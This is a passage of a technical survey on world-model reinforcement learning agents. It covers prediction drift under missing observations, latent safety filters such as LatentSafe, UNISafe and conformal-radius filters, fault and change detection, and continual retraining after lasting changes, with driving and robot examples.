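An agent also can't always be cautious. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim et al., 2025) points out that a car facing a sudden obstacle can't wait for its slower sensors, and that even braking may be the wrong response. In the paper's simulated robot-arm tasks, an agent that paused until a new observation arrived almost never succeeded on three of four tasks, even with delays of at most five steps. The agent failed because it ran out of time in 50-step episodes, not because it had accidents,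 but a car in moving traffic also has limited time to act.

### How long an agent can act on predictions

Every step without an observation adds some error to the latent state. As before, let $\varepsilon$ be the most that one step can add and $L$ the most that one step can multiply an existing error. If the agent starts from an accurate state and can tolerate a total error of $E$, then for $L>1$ it can safely continue for at least

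$$k = \frac{\ln\!\big(1+(L-1)E/\varepsilon\big)}{\ln L}$$

steps, rounded down. Suppose the error in the car's position grows by up to 5 cm per step, and the car can tolerate an error of 1 m. With $L=1.1$, the guarantee lasts for 11 steps, or about half a second at 20 steps a second. A model with half the error per step would extend it only to 16 steps, because most of the later error comes from multiplying the earlier error. With $L=1$, the original model would last for 20 steps. With $L=0.9$, the error could never exceed 50 cm, so drift alone would set no limit.

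Real models differ in the same way. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models on predictions of increasing length. MoSim was fairly accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The errors of three other models depended less on prediction length, possibly because these models gradually lost information about the starting situation and relied on general patterns of motion instead. When used for driving, a model like this would keep predicting plausible traffic, but its predictions might no longer match the traffic around the car.

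In *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024), Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues measured how drift affects an agent's behaviour. They trained DreamerV3 normally, then tested it with observations that arrived a fixed number of steps late. The agent used its world model to predict the current latent state from the old one and acted on the prediction. The table shows average returns for four simulated tasks in which the agent received joint positions and similar readings instead of images. Returns are comparable only within a row.

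| Task | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 305.9 | 306.3 | 302.3 | 297.8 |
| Cartpole Balance | 992.4 | 990.0 | 980.4 | 511.9 |
| Walker Walk | 732.5 | 389.5 | 230.6 | 170.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,370 | 1,280 | 420 | 150 |

The swimming robot's performance hardly dropped even when it acted on predictions 20 steps ahead. The running cheetah's return was 62% lower at five steps than at two, and 96% lower at 20. On Cartpole, performance was almost unchanged up to ten steps and then fell by half, so a good result after a short gap doesn't guarantee a good result after one twice as long. The safe limit varies by task, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

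These agents were always the stated number of steps behind, whereas a car that loses its view for 20 frames is one step behind at first and 20 steps behind only at the end. A single loss of view should therefore do less harm than the table suggests, unless the car crashes during it.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tested gaps between observations on a simulated robot arm with variants of familiar tasks. Success stayed above 90% when the planner received a new observation only every ten control steps, but the arm failed when the interval was 25 steps. The planner also received nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration, which a car in unexpected glare wouldn't have. In a test without those subgoals, a planner that planned 30 steps ahead completed 36% of tasks from the first observation alone and 52% when it received a new observation after every step.

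Training the policy on states that include predictions can extend the limit. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues did this with a version of DreamerV3 that makes almost the same substitution as WISER, using the posterior for every step whose observation has arrived and the prior for every other step. On four robot-arm tasks with delays of about 20 steps in 50-step episodes, their agent succeeded in 91%, 100%, 45% and 100% of attempts. An agent that treated the latest available frame as current succeeded in 12%, 100%, 5% and 25%.

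When Karamzade and colleagues trained the agent without delays and added them only at test time, its average return was lower on three of six other tasks, about the same on two and higher on one. WISER's policy might likewise benefit from practice with rejected frames. But their agent eventually received every delayed observation and could use it to correct its memory, while WISER never recovers a frame lost to glare.

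Even a perfect model couldn't remove the limit, because some events are random. The 2024 study by Karamzade and colleagues includes a small mathematical example. At each step, the agent is in one of two situations that call for different actions, and the wrong action can end its rewards permanently. The situation is random, with probability $\delta$ of being the less common one. If the agent learns its situation one step late, the best it can achieve, as a fraction of what it could achieve without the delay, is

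$$\frac{1-\gamma}{(1-\gamma\delta)\,(1-\gamma(1-\delta))},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\delta=0$, nothing is random and the delay costs nothing. When $\delta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent can achieve only about 4% of the value, although it knows the rules exactly and is just one step behind. On an empty road, a car might drive safely on predictions for several seconds. Near a school, it might not be safe for even one.

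WISER's state machine has no time limit and stays in predictive mode until a frame passes the check. The agent also cannot rely on its own uncertainty to decide when to stop predicting, because Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement can stay low while a rollout's physical error keeps growing. The policy in WISER's agents trained on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, or three quarters of a second at 20 steps a second. This gives a rough idea of how long a stretch of pure prediction it has handled in training.

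A designer could therefore limit how many frames in a row the agent may reject, and hand control to a backup system when the agent reaches that limit. Blanking the camera for longer and longer periods in a simulator would show when the car starts to leave its lane. For the limit to protect pedestrians too, some of them would have to enter the simulated road while the camera is blank.

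## Intervening before an unsafe action

A limit on rejected frames helps only if a backup system can take over, and that system needs to know when to act and what to do. Wang and colleagues apply the same standard to monitors in general. They count an alarm without a timely and available response as evidence of diagnosis, not of protection. An agent can respond to an alarm in several ways:

- It can stop. This usually suits a robot arm at a table, but a car that halts in a fast lane creates a new hazard. Pulling over, the manoeuvre in WISER's test, is a gentler version.
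- It can hand control to a person, who may need several seconds to understand the scene.
- It can restrict its planning to familiar states.
- It can use a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones.

### Keeping plans near familiar states

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, made DINO-WM's planner pay a price for unfamiliarity. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on latent states from the world model's own training images. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest cost

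$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r^{z_i},$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r^{z_i}$ is the reconstruction error of each predicted state along the way, and $w$ sets the price. The score needs no new observation, so the planner can use it before the robot moves.

Suppose one plan ends 0.30 from the goal with a total reconstruction error of 1.2, and another ends 0.40 away with an error of 0.4. Without the penalty, the planner picks the first. With $w=0.25$, the penalized distances are 0.60 and 0.50, so it picks the second.

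Jing and Boularias tested this in simulation on pushing small particles, pushing a rope and moving a cloth, with deliberately small training sets. The penalty reduced the mismatch between the final arrangement and the goal by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, using the best weight for that task. A weight of 0.125 was best for the rope but made the particle results worse than with no penalty, and the cloth results went up and down as the weight increased. If the weight is too high, the goal has little influence on the plan.

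The method also measures familiarity rather than safety. If the training data include crashes, a crash is familiar. Jing and Boularias acknowledge the opposite problem, a bias against states missing from the data. This bias could matter when a car needs to swerve onto an empty verge it has never driven on.

### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter tries to measure danger directly. It starts with a margin function $l(z)$, a classifier trained on recordings labelled safe or failed. The margin is positive in safe states and negative in failures. A car can be beyond saving before it hits anything, so the filter also learns a value function,

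$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{\,l(z_t),\ \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\},$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the latent state the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the lowest margin the car will reach if it drives as safely as it can from now on.

For example, a car is approaching a stationary lorry, and its best option is to brake hard. At 40 km/h, the margin might go from 0.8 to 0.5 and end at 0.3 when the car stops, so the value is 0.3. At 70 km/h from the same spot, the margin might go from 0.8 to 0.2 and then to −0.4, so the value is −0.4. The current margin is 0.8 in both cases, but at the higher speed the car can no longer avoid the crash.

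Alongside the value function, the filter learns a fallback policy that chooses the safest action. At every step, the filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. If the value of that state is above a threshold $\delta$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presented this design, which later papers call LatentSafe. One of its tests used a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem simple enough that the filter could be compared with a numerical solution. The value function and the fallback policy both learn inside the world model's imagination, so they learn its mistakes too. If the model predicts that a car entering an unfamiliar region will teleport to safety, as it did in Seo and colleagues' experiment, the filter learns that the region is safe.

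### UNISafe: unfamiliar transitions count as failures

Seo and colleagues designed UNISafe to correct this. It measures the uncertainty $u_t$ of each imagined transition by ensemble disagreement, with the predicted randomness removed, and changes the margin to

$$\min\{\,l(z_t),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u_t)\,\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. When the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative, just as it is in a crash. The value function therefore learns to avoid both unfamiliar transitions and the states that lead to them inevitably. Conformal calibration on normal recordings sets $\epsilon$.

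In the main simulated test, the block-pulling task, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues paired each filter with a DreamerV3 policy and with a diffusion policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. A harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Policy and task | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
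|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, normal | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Diffusion, normal | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| Diffusion, harder | None | 17% | 58% | 25% |
| | LatentSafe | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| | UNISafe | 38% | 31% | 31% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures in all three cases. With the diffusion policy on the normal task, it cut failures by 29 percentage points, but most of those failures seem to have become unfinished attempts, which rose by 24 points while successes rose by only 5. LatentSafe did worse than no filter with the diffusion policy, so an overconfident filter can cause harm.

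The benefit of UNISafe depends on how well the training data cover failures. In the simulated car test, the team used 1,000 expert drives and varied the number of random drives added to them. With no random drives, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy at recognising unsafe states was 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500 or more, both scored 0.97.

Seo and colleagues used a real Jenga-playing robot to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with the UNISafe filter and 82% with LatentSafe. But every recording had ended in failure, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move.

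UNISafe also stops the robot and asks for human help when even the fallback action has an uncertainty above $\epsilon$. In the Jenga examples, a recoloured block didn't trigger a halt, but images far from the training data did. The filter otherwise assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions, such as glare, appear.

### Widening the margin after a wrong prediction

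A car on a slippery road can be in danger while every member of the ensemble makes the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal therefore base their filter on errors the world model has just made. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. Encode the new frame and measure the one-step latent error.
2. Add the error to a list of earlier ones and use the list to set a radius.
3. Predict the next latent state under the proposed action.
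4. Search all latent states within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. Let the action go ahead if this worst value is above $\delta$. Otherwise, use the fallback policy.

The radius is small after accurate predictions, so the filter behaves much like LatentSafe. Large errors increase the radius, so the filter accounts for worse possibilities and intervenes earlier.

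The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose behaviour changes over time. One of their examples was stock volatility, where a method with a fixed error level failed on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis and the adaptive one held up. The user chooses a target miss rate $\alpha$, and the method adjusts a working rate $\alpha_t$ after every step:

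$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The next radius is roughly the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of the recorded errors. With a larger $\lambda$, the radius adjusts faster but is less stable.

Cao and Bansal used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, so a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. Suppose that after 20 steps with four misses, $\alpha_t$ is back at 0.20. The radius is the 17th smallest of the 20 errors, which is 1.2, and the three larger errors are 1.3, 1.4 and 1.7. The next error is 1.5, a miss, so

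$$\alpha_{t+1} = 0.20 + 0.05\,(0.2-1) = 0.16.$$

The list now has 21 errors, and the formula selects the 19th smallest, so the radius grows to 1.4. If the worst safety value is 0.18 within the old radius and 0.12 within the new one, and $\delta$ is 0.15, the fallback policy takes over.

Several misses in a row have a much stronger effect. Five in a row bring $\alpha_t$ from 0.20 to zero, which raises the radius to its maximum, $q_{\max}$. At 15 steps a second, this takes a third of a second. Without a maximum, the search could include latent states that correspond to nothing physically possible. The filter also starts each run at the maximum radius, because it has no recent errors on which to base a smaller one.

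### What the coverage theorem guarantees

The theorem limits how often the latent error can exceed the radius. Over $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which it does so is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

The first and last terms come from Gibbs and Candès, whose result holds for any sequence of errors. The middle term is needed because the radius has a maximum, $q_{\max}$. Cao and Bansal set $q_{\max}$ from calibration runs so that, in a share $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ of comparable runs, no more than a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the errors exceed it. This step requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. They point out that the filter's interventions can break this assumption, because the calibration runs may contain no recovery manoeuvres.

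The bound is loose in practice. With the settings from the simulated arm ($\alpha_{\text{traj}}=0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.05$), up to 47% of the errors in a 100-step run could exceed the radius. Even in a very long run, up to 30% could. These large errors could also all come just before a crash.

The theorem covers only prediction errors, so it does not rule out accidents. The radius can cover the true latent state even when the value function assigns that state the wrong value or the fallback policy outputs a bad action. Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

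### The slippery car

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. Its world model had learned from 1,500 drives on normal ground, and the test added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the example run, the car entered the zone at step 10, but UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Maps of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

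The car also crashed with ACoFi, another adaptive filter. ACoFi changes its threshold when the value function differs from its own training target, but both came from the same incorrect world model and stayed close for several steps. The latent error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

This is a single illustrative run, but *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar ensemble failure. Its agent in the CARLA driving simulator avoided no obstacles unless it received their true coordinates. The ensemble's disagreement identified obstacles barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

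### A simulated arm and 480 hardware runs

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In familiar conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other methods. When Cao and Bansal made the world model less reliable, by changing the length of its time step or delaying its observations by up to four steps, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

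UNISafe had even fewer failures under these changes, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar. Each time, the fallback policy took over, and the arm stalled. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the value can recover once the arm has moved away from the vase, and the original policy can then continue. The filter still left more attempts unfinished than before the changes, partly because that policy was not trained to resume after an interruption. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a broken vase. That is reasonable for this robot, but stalling may be dangerous for a car at a junction.

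In the hardware test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers prepared 20 successful and 20 failed recordings for each of three conditions and replayed all 120 with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. A run counts as a rescue if the filter prevented the failure that occurred in the recording.

| Condition | Rescues |
|---|---|
| Familiar throws | Many with every filter |
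| Tomato jerked out of the pan | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe, few with LatentSafe and ACoFi |
| Observations delayed by 10 steps | Most with Cao and Bansal's filter, half as many with the next best |

The delayed-observation condition is the most relevant to sensor faults. The ensemble detected little that was unfamiliar because the old frames looked normal, but the latent error stayed high because those frames no longer matched the arm's movements. This advantage may not carry over to a task with feedback, because the replayed actions couldn't respond to the filter. For the same reason, UNISafe couldn't get stuck in the loop that stalled it in simulation.

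Searching for the worst state slowed Cao and Bansal's filter to about 40 milliseconds per step on a high-end graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. This was fast enough for the arm, which ran at 15 steps a second and so had 67 milliseconds per step. A car running at 20 steps a second would have only 10 milliseconds left for everything else.

### When the encoder hides the hazard

All these filters depend on what the encoder keeps. If the encoder gives the same code to a clear road and a blocked one, the filter has to refuse both to be safe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the effect of this in a simulated maze. A planner pushed a ball toward a goal, and a block visible only in the camera image could be in the way. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked.

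Researchers compared three filters. The first used the planner's own latent state, the second used a world model that had also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Planner stopped | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
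| Planner's latent state | 30% | 15% | 61% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 68% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 22% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%.

The planner's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes where only the block's position determined whether an action was safe, the filter using this encoder never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. The filter using the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. The problem didn't show up in the 2% calibration because walls caused most of the danger, and the filter handled walls well. A filter can therefore meet an average guarantee while missing a particular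 hazard far more often.

The study covers one maze and one world model, but it shows a risk in training encoders to ignore distractors. Whatever the encoder discards is also missing from the latent prediction error, so Cao and Bansal's filter couldn't have reacted to the block either. A separate safety encoder avoids this but requires another network and a set of labelled failures.

### Testing more than the alarm

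Wang and colleagues recommend timing the whole response. Detection latency runs from the start of the hazard to the first usable alarm. Intervention latency runs from the alarm until the response takes effect, and recovery time runs from entering an unsafe state until the system is operating safely again. If a car needs 0.10 seconds to detect a hazard, 0.04 seconds to compute a response and 0.20 seconds to apply the brakes, it travels 4.7 metres at 50 km/h before it starts to slow down.

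They also want evaluations to report false alarms per hour of operation, unnecessary interventions and unfinished tasks, because a robot can avoid most collisions by stopping every task. The filter studies do count unfinished tasks. But a count of failures doesn't show whether the alarm came too late or the fallback policy had no good action left, and these problems need different fixes.

Small samples also limit the conclusions. If a filter rescued all 20 recordings in one condition, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

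The response can also fail, so Wang and colleagues suggest testing it with delayed alarms, faulty sensors and an unavailable backup controller. They warn that a filter can share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same camera or latent state. Even a separate safety encoder doesn't help if glare hides the obstacle from the camera. An emergency brake that uses lidar would be less likely to fail at the same time.

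A filter also leaves the world model unchanged. If a workshop fits a car with weaker brakes, Cao and Bansal's filter may detect large errors and intervene early on every trip. This could prevent crashes, but the model would keep making the same wrong predictions.

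## Retraining after a lasting change

If weak brakes make a car's world model wrong on every trip, the obvious remedy is to train the model on the car's recent driving until its predictions match the new stopping distance. A burst of glare is no reason to retrain, so an agent must first decide whether its surprise comes from a passing fault or a lasting change.

*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) studied how people handle this problem. Participants moved a shield around a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon at its centre. In some blocks, the cannon held its aim for a while and then swung to a random new position, so a shot far from the shield usually meant the shield should move. In others, the aim drifted slowly and an occasional stray shot landed anywhere on the circle, so it was best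 to ignore a distant shot. Surprising shots made people learn more when the cannon could swing and less when shots could stray. A brain response called the P300 rose with surprise in both cases, so the size of the surprise didn't determine how much to learn.

Suppose a car encounters bursts of glare 100 times as often as lasting changes, and both raise surprise by the same amount. After one surprising step, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of glare. If a burst has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, every further surprising step multiplies those odds by 0.9. A lasting change becomes the likelier explanation after 44 more steps, or about two seconds at 20 steps a second. If bursts last ten seconds on average, reaching that point takes about 46 seconds.

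### Persistence, reward and the affected variables

Waiting doesn't help distinguish a dirty lens from weak brakes, because a lens can stay dirty for as long as brakes stay weak. The table shows how four events might look to a car with several sensors.

| Event | Duration | Effect on reward | What differs from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Seconds | Falls if the car misreads the road | Camera only |
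| Dirty lens | Until someone cleans it | Falls if the car misreads the road | Camera only |
| Pothole | An instant | Little | The car's motion, briefly |
| Weak brakes | Until someone repairs them | Falls when the car stops late | The car's motion whenever it brakes |

No single column is enough to distinguish the faults from the lasting change. A fall in reward shows that something matters for the task but doesn't identify the cause, and weak brakes don't reduce reward on an open road. The agent can learn more from which variables are affected, since weak brakes change the camera, lidar and wheel sensor readings alike.

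There are also statistical limits on using persistence to detect a lasting change. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, analysed streams in which up to a fixed share of readings can take any value. If the real change is small compared with the distortion those readings can cause, no method can detect it reliably. Even an enormous change takes a minimum time to confirm, because a few extreme readings in a row could still be outliers. If 5% of readings are corrupted, the chance that five in a row are all corrupted is about three in ten million. But this assumes, as Tang and colleagues do, that readings are independent, whereas glare corrupts many frames in succession.

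*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) describes a persistence test for a DreamerV3 agent that keeps training. The test applies CUSUM, the running total of excess error, to the model's dynamics loss, because surprise on individual new steps proved too weak and noisy. Every 100 frames, the detector compares a new loss value with the previous 100 values. If the loss stays 2.5 standard deviations above its recent average, the total passes the alarm threshold on about the fifth value. When Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walker, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in three runs, with no earlier false alarms. However, the runs contained no temporary faults, and a single value more than 8.5 standard deviations above average could also trigger the alarm.

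### AWARE: changed machine or unexplained error

AWARE, published in October 2026, looks at what kind of change would explain the error. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, designed it to monitor machinery from outside, using only cameras. They tested it on a robotic crane with three motors and a hanging load. It works as follows:

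1. In simulation, the researchers vary the strength and inertia of each motor and the mass of the load. One network learns to estimate a code for these parameters from the last 64 steps of movements and commands, about three seconds. A world model learns to predict the next state using that code.
2. A few normal runs on the real crane establish the usual range of the code and of the prediction error.
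3. The first score, $E_{\text{lat}}$, measures how far the current code lies from its usual range. It should rise when a motor weakens.
4. The second score, $E_{\text{pred}}$, does the same for the prediction error, after dividing the error by the spread the model predicted. It should rise when something outside the known parameters happens, such as a blow to the load.
5. Each score has its own threshold, and either one can raise the alarm.

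The world model keeps using the healthy crane's code while it computes $E_{\text{pred}}$. If it used the latest estimate instead, it would adjust its predictions to the weak motor and the error would shrink.

The test data were 240 real crane trajectories, 80 normal and 160 with an anomaly. In 40 of the anomalous runs, something struck the load or cable. In the other 120, one motor ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. The table gives average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detector becomes more sensitive. RWM is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

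| Method | Precise motion capture | Noisy cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| Random signal | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RWM | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AWARE, $E_{\text{pred}}$ only | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| AWARE, $E_{\text{lat}}$ only | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AWARE, both scores | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With noisy cameras, AWARE's average precision was 26% higher than RWM's. Prediction error lost almost half its usefulness when the measurements became noisy, while the parameter estimate lost much less, probably because it uses several seconds of movement. AWARE identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases with cameras and 93% with motion capture. Its estimates took about four seconds to settle.

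The two scores responded to different events, largely as intended. $E_{\text{lat}}$ mostly detected motors running at 75% and 50% of normal speed, and $E_{\text{pred}}$ was far better at detecting collisions. But $E_{\text{lat}}$ was less reliable for motors at 25% and 0%, which were outside the simulated range. A severe lasting fault can therefore look like unexplained error, so an agent that retrained only when $E_{\text{lat}}$ rose might not retrain after a motor stopped working.

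Beddow and colleagues also excluded perception failures, such as a blocked camera, from their data. The results therefore show that AWARE can distinguish a weak motor from a collision, but not whether it can distinguish either from a dirty lens. The researchers also warn that a harmless move to new operating conditions may trigger false alarms. AWARE only detects and diagnoses the problem, so something else has to respond to it.

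### Robots that start and stop their own retraining

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, published in March, automated the response. Their method extends the forecast errors from their quadcopter study:

1. Train a DreamerV3 agent until its performance settles, then deploy it.
2. At every step, predict the next 15 observations and rewards, and later compare them with what happened.
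3. Track the rolling mean and standard deviation of both errors. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, start retraining.
4. Continue to operate the robot, and train the world model and policy with DreamerV3's usual procedure, using only data collected after the change.
5. Stop when performance has recovered and the learning signals have settled.

Step 5 uses the reward, both forecast errors and three internal signals. The dynamics loss shows whether the world model is still learning how the robot moves. The advantage magnitude shows whether the policy is still finding better actions, and the value loss shows whether its estimates of long-term reward are consistent. The policy learns inside the world model, so it can appear to have finished learning while the model is still poor. Domberg and Schildbach say that no single measure is enough.

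| Robot | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker, ten runs | Gear ratio of one random joint halved | Most signals near their old levels in under 10,000 steps, or 2 minutes of simulated time |
| Simulated ANYmal, nine runs | Motors of one hind leg cut to a third of their speed | Steady walking after about 5,000 steps, or 4 minutes, on average |
| Real model car | Move from simulation to a real track | Stable driving after about 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes |
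| Same car | Socks on the rear wheels | Stable but slower driving within about 10,000 steps |

The walker still tripped occasionally and earned slightly less reward than before. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, stabilised its gait fairly quickly, but the slowest run didn't finish retraining until 17,000 steps after the damage. In another run its learning signals never settled and retraining failed, though a system that can recognise such a failure can at least call for help.

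When the one-tenth-scale car first drove on the real track, its observation error surged and it crashed into the walls. Its reward took about 40,000 steps to reach the level it had in simulation, which is just over half an hour at 20 steps a second.

The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but its average observation error barely changed. Averaging over all variables hid a clear peak in the angular velocity error, so it was important to monitor reward as well as observations.

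These tests show that a robot can recover from a lasting change without a person starting or stopping the training. They are weaker evidence about the decision to retrain, because none of them included a sensor fault. The three-standard-deviation rule doesn't check how long an error lasts or what caused it, so a burst of glare could start retraining too.

### How much old experience to keep

Domberg and Schildbach discard all data from before the change because it may describe a robot that no longer exists. If the car had continued to train on its old drives, they argue, it might have gone on cornering too fast in its socks. But old data can also be useful, and Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the trade-off for a simple case. Suppose an agent estimates one number, such as its average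 stopping distance, from $n_o$ old measurements and $n_f$ new ones. If the true value has shifted by $M$ and single measurements have variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight for the old data is

$$\beta^\star = \frac{1}{1 + n_f/n_o + n_f M^2/\sigma^2}.$$

With 1,000 old stops, 10 new ones and a standard deviation of 1 m in stopping distance, the old data should get 90% of the weight if the brakes have lengthened the average stop by 10 cm. If they have lengthened it by 2 m, the old data should get about 2%.

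Yang and colleagues then tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walker whose motors changed. The table shows average returns when the agent trained on all its data, on the latest 10,000 steps, or, using a method called WMAR, on a deliberately varied sample of old and new data.

| Change | All data | Recent data | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
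| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped after a large permanent change and hurt in the other two cases. The boundary was sharp in a separate set of runs, where discarding old data raised the return by 68 when motor strength fell to 50% but lowered it by 154 when strength fell to 60%. The varied sample looks like the safest choice if nobody knows whether the old conditions will return, although it also lowered the return by 120 when nothing had changed.

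Another version cleared its stored data once, when the change happened, which is close to what Domberg and Schildbach do. It scored 425 after the permanent loss of strength, compared with 220 for an agent that kept all its data. When full strength kept returning, it scored 312, compared with 487 for the agent that kept all its data.

Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of strategy, using the robot's own movements to estimate how large the change was and whether older data was out of date. In all five runs, their detector found the permanent halving of strength one episode after it happened, but the selection rule chose the better strategy in only three. It chose correctly in 19 of 24 recorded histories. The rule also chose in hindsight, with each full history available, so an agent choosing during operation would probably do worse.

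Discarding the learned model along with the data seems to be a mistake. In Yang's earlier test with doubled gravity, an agent that restarted its dynamics model had an average score of 171 over the first 30,000 frames, compared with 323 for one that discarded only old data. The two agents later reached similar scores.

### Forgetting old skills

Retraining can also overwrite what the network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If the workshop later repairs the brakes, a car that has adapted to weak ones may stop too abruptly. Domberg and Schildbach accept this risk and do not try to preserve old skills. Silva and colleagues avoided forgetting in 2006 by keeping a separate model and policy for each set of conditions, but their agent had to learn every new set from scratch.

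Agents can also forget safety rules. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, using simulated robots that had to stay below a speed limit while repeatedly losing and regaining legs. Existing methods generally failed to both respect the safety constraints and retain old skills. Penalising changes to network weights that had mattered earlier helped only partly. The task was also easier than a real one, because the agents knew when their bodies had changed and had to obey the rules only on average, rather than at every moment.

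### Learning without a reward signal

A deployed robot may not receive a reward. The model car's reward depended on forward speed and collisions, but a real car would need a measure of good driving that also covers near misses and passenger comfort. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that agents should never stop learning where such feedback exists. One of their examples is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which learns from the outcomes of its matches.

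A planning agent can retrain after a change without new rewards. In *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a network learns before deployment to score encoded images by how well the task is going. After a change, the agent freezes this network and the image encoder. It trains only the part of the world model that predicts the effects of actions, using the observations that follow each action as targets.

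The method improved planning after all eight changes tested, such as rotated controls and delayed motors. After 500 episodes, five-step prediction error had fallen by 83% on average. The mean best planning score rose from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change was permanent, and the researchers didn't measure forgetting.

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) resets the model to its original state at the start of every episode. This keeps a mistaken update from lasting, but the agent has to learn about its weak brakes again on every trip. JEPA-TTT outperformed an adapted version of AdaJEPA on all eight changes. In a separate comparison with the same number of updates, carrying the learned weights from one episode to the next raised the best score from 0.289 to 0.729. However, carrying the weights over would also preserve anything the model learned from a faulty sensor.

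### When a sensor fault becomes normal

If a car's speed sensor starts to read 20% low, retraining teaches the model to expect the low readings. Surprise then returns to normal and no longer indicates the fault, which is still there. A policy that holds the reading at 50 km/h now drives the car at 62.5 km/h, and a reward based on the same sensor looks normal too.

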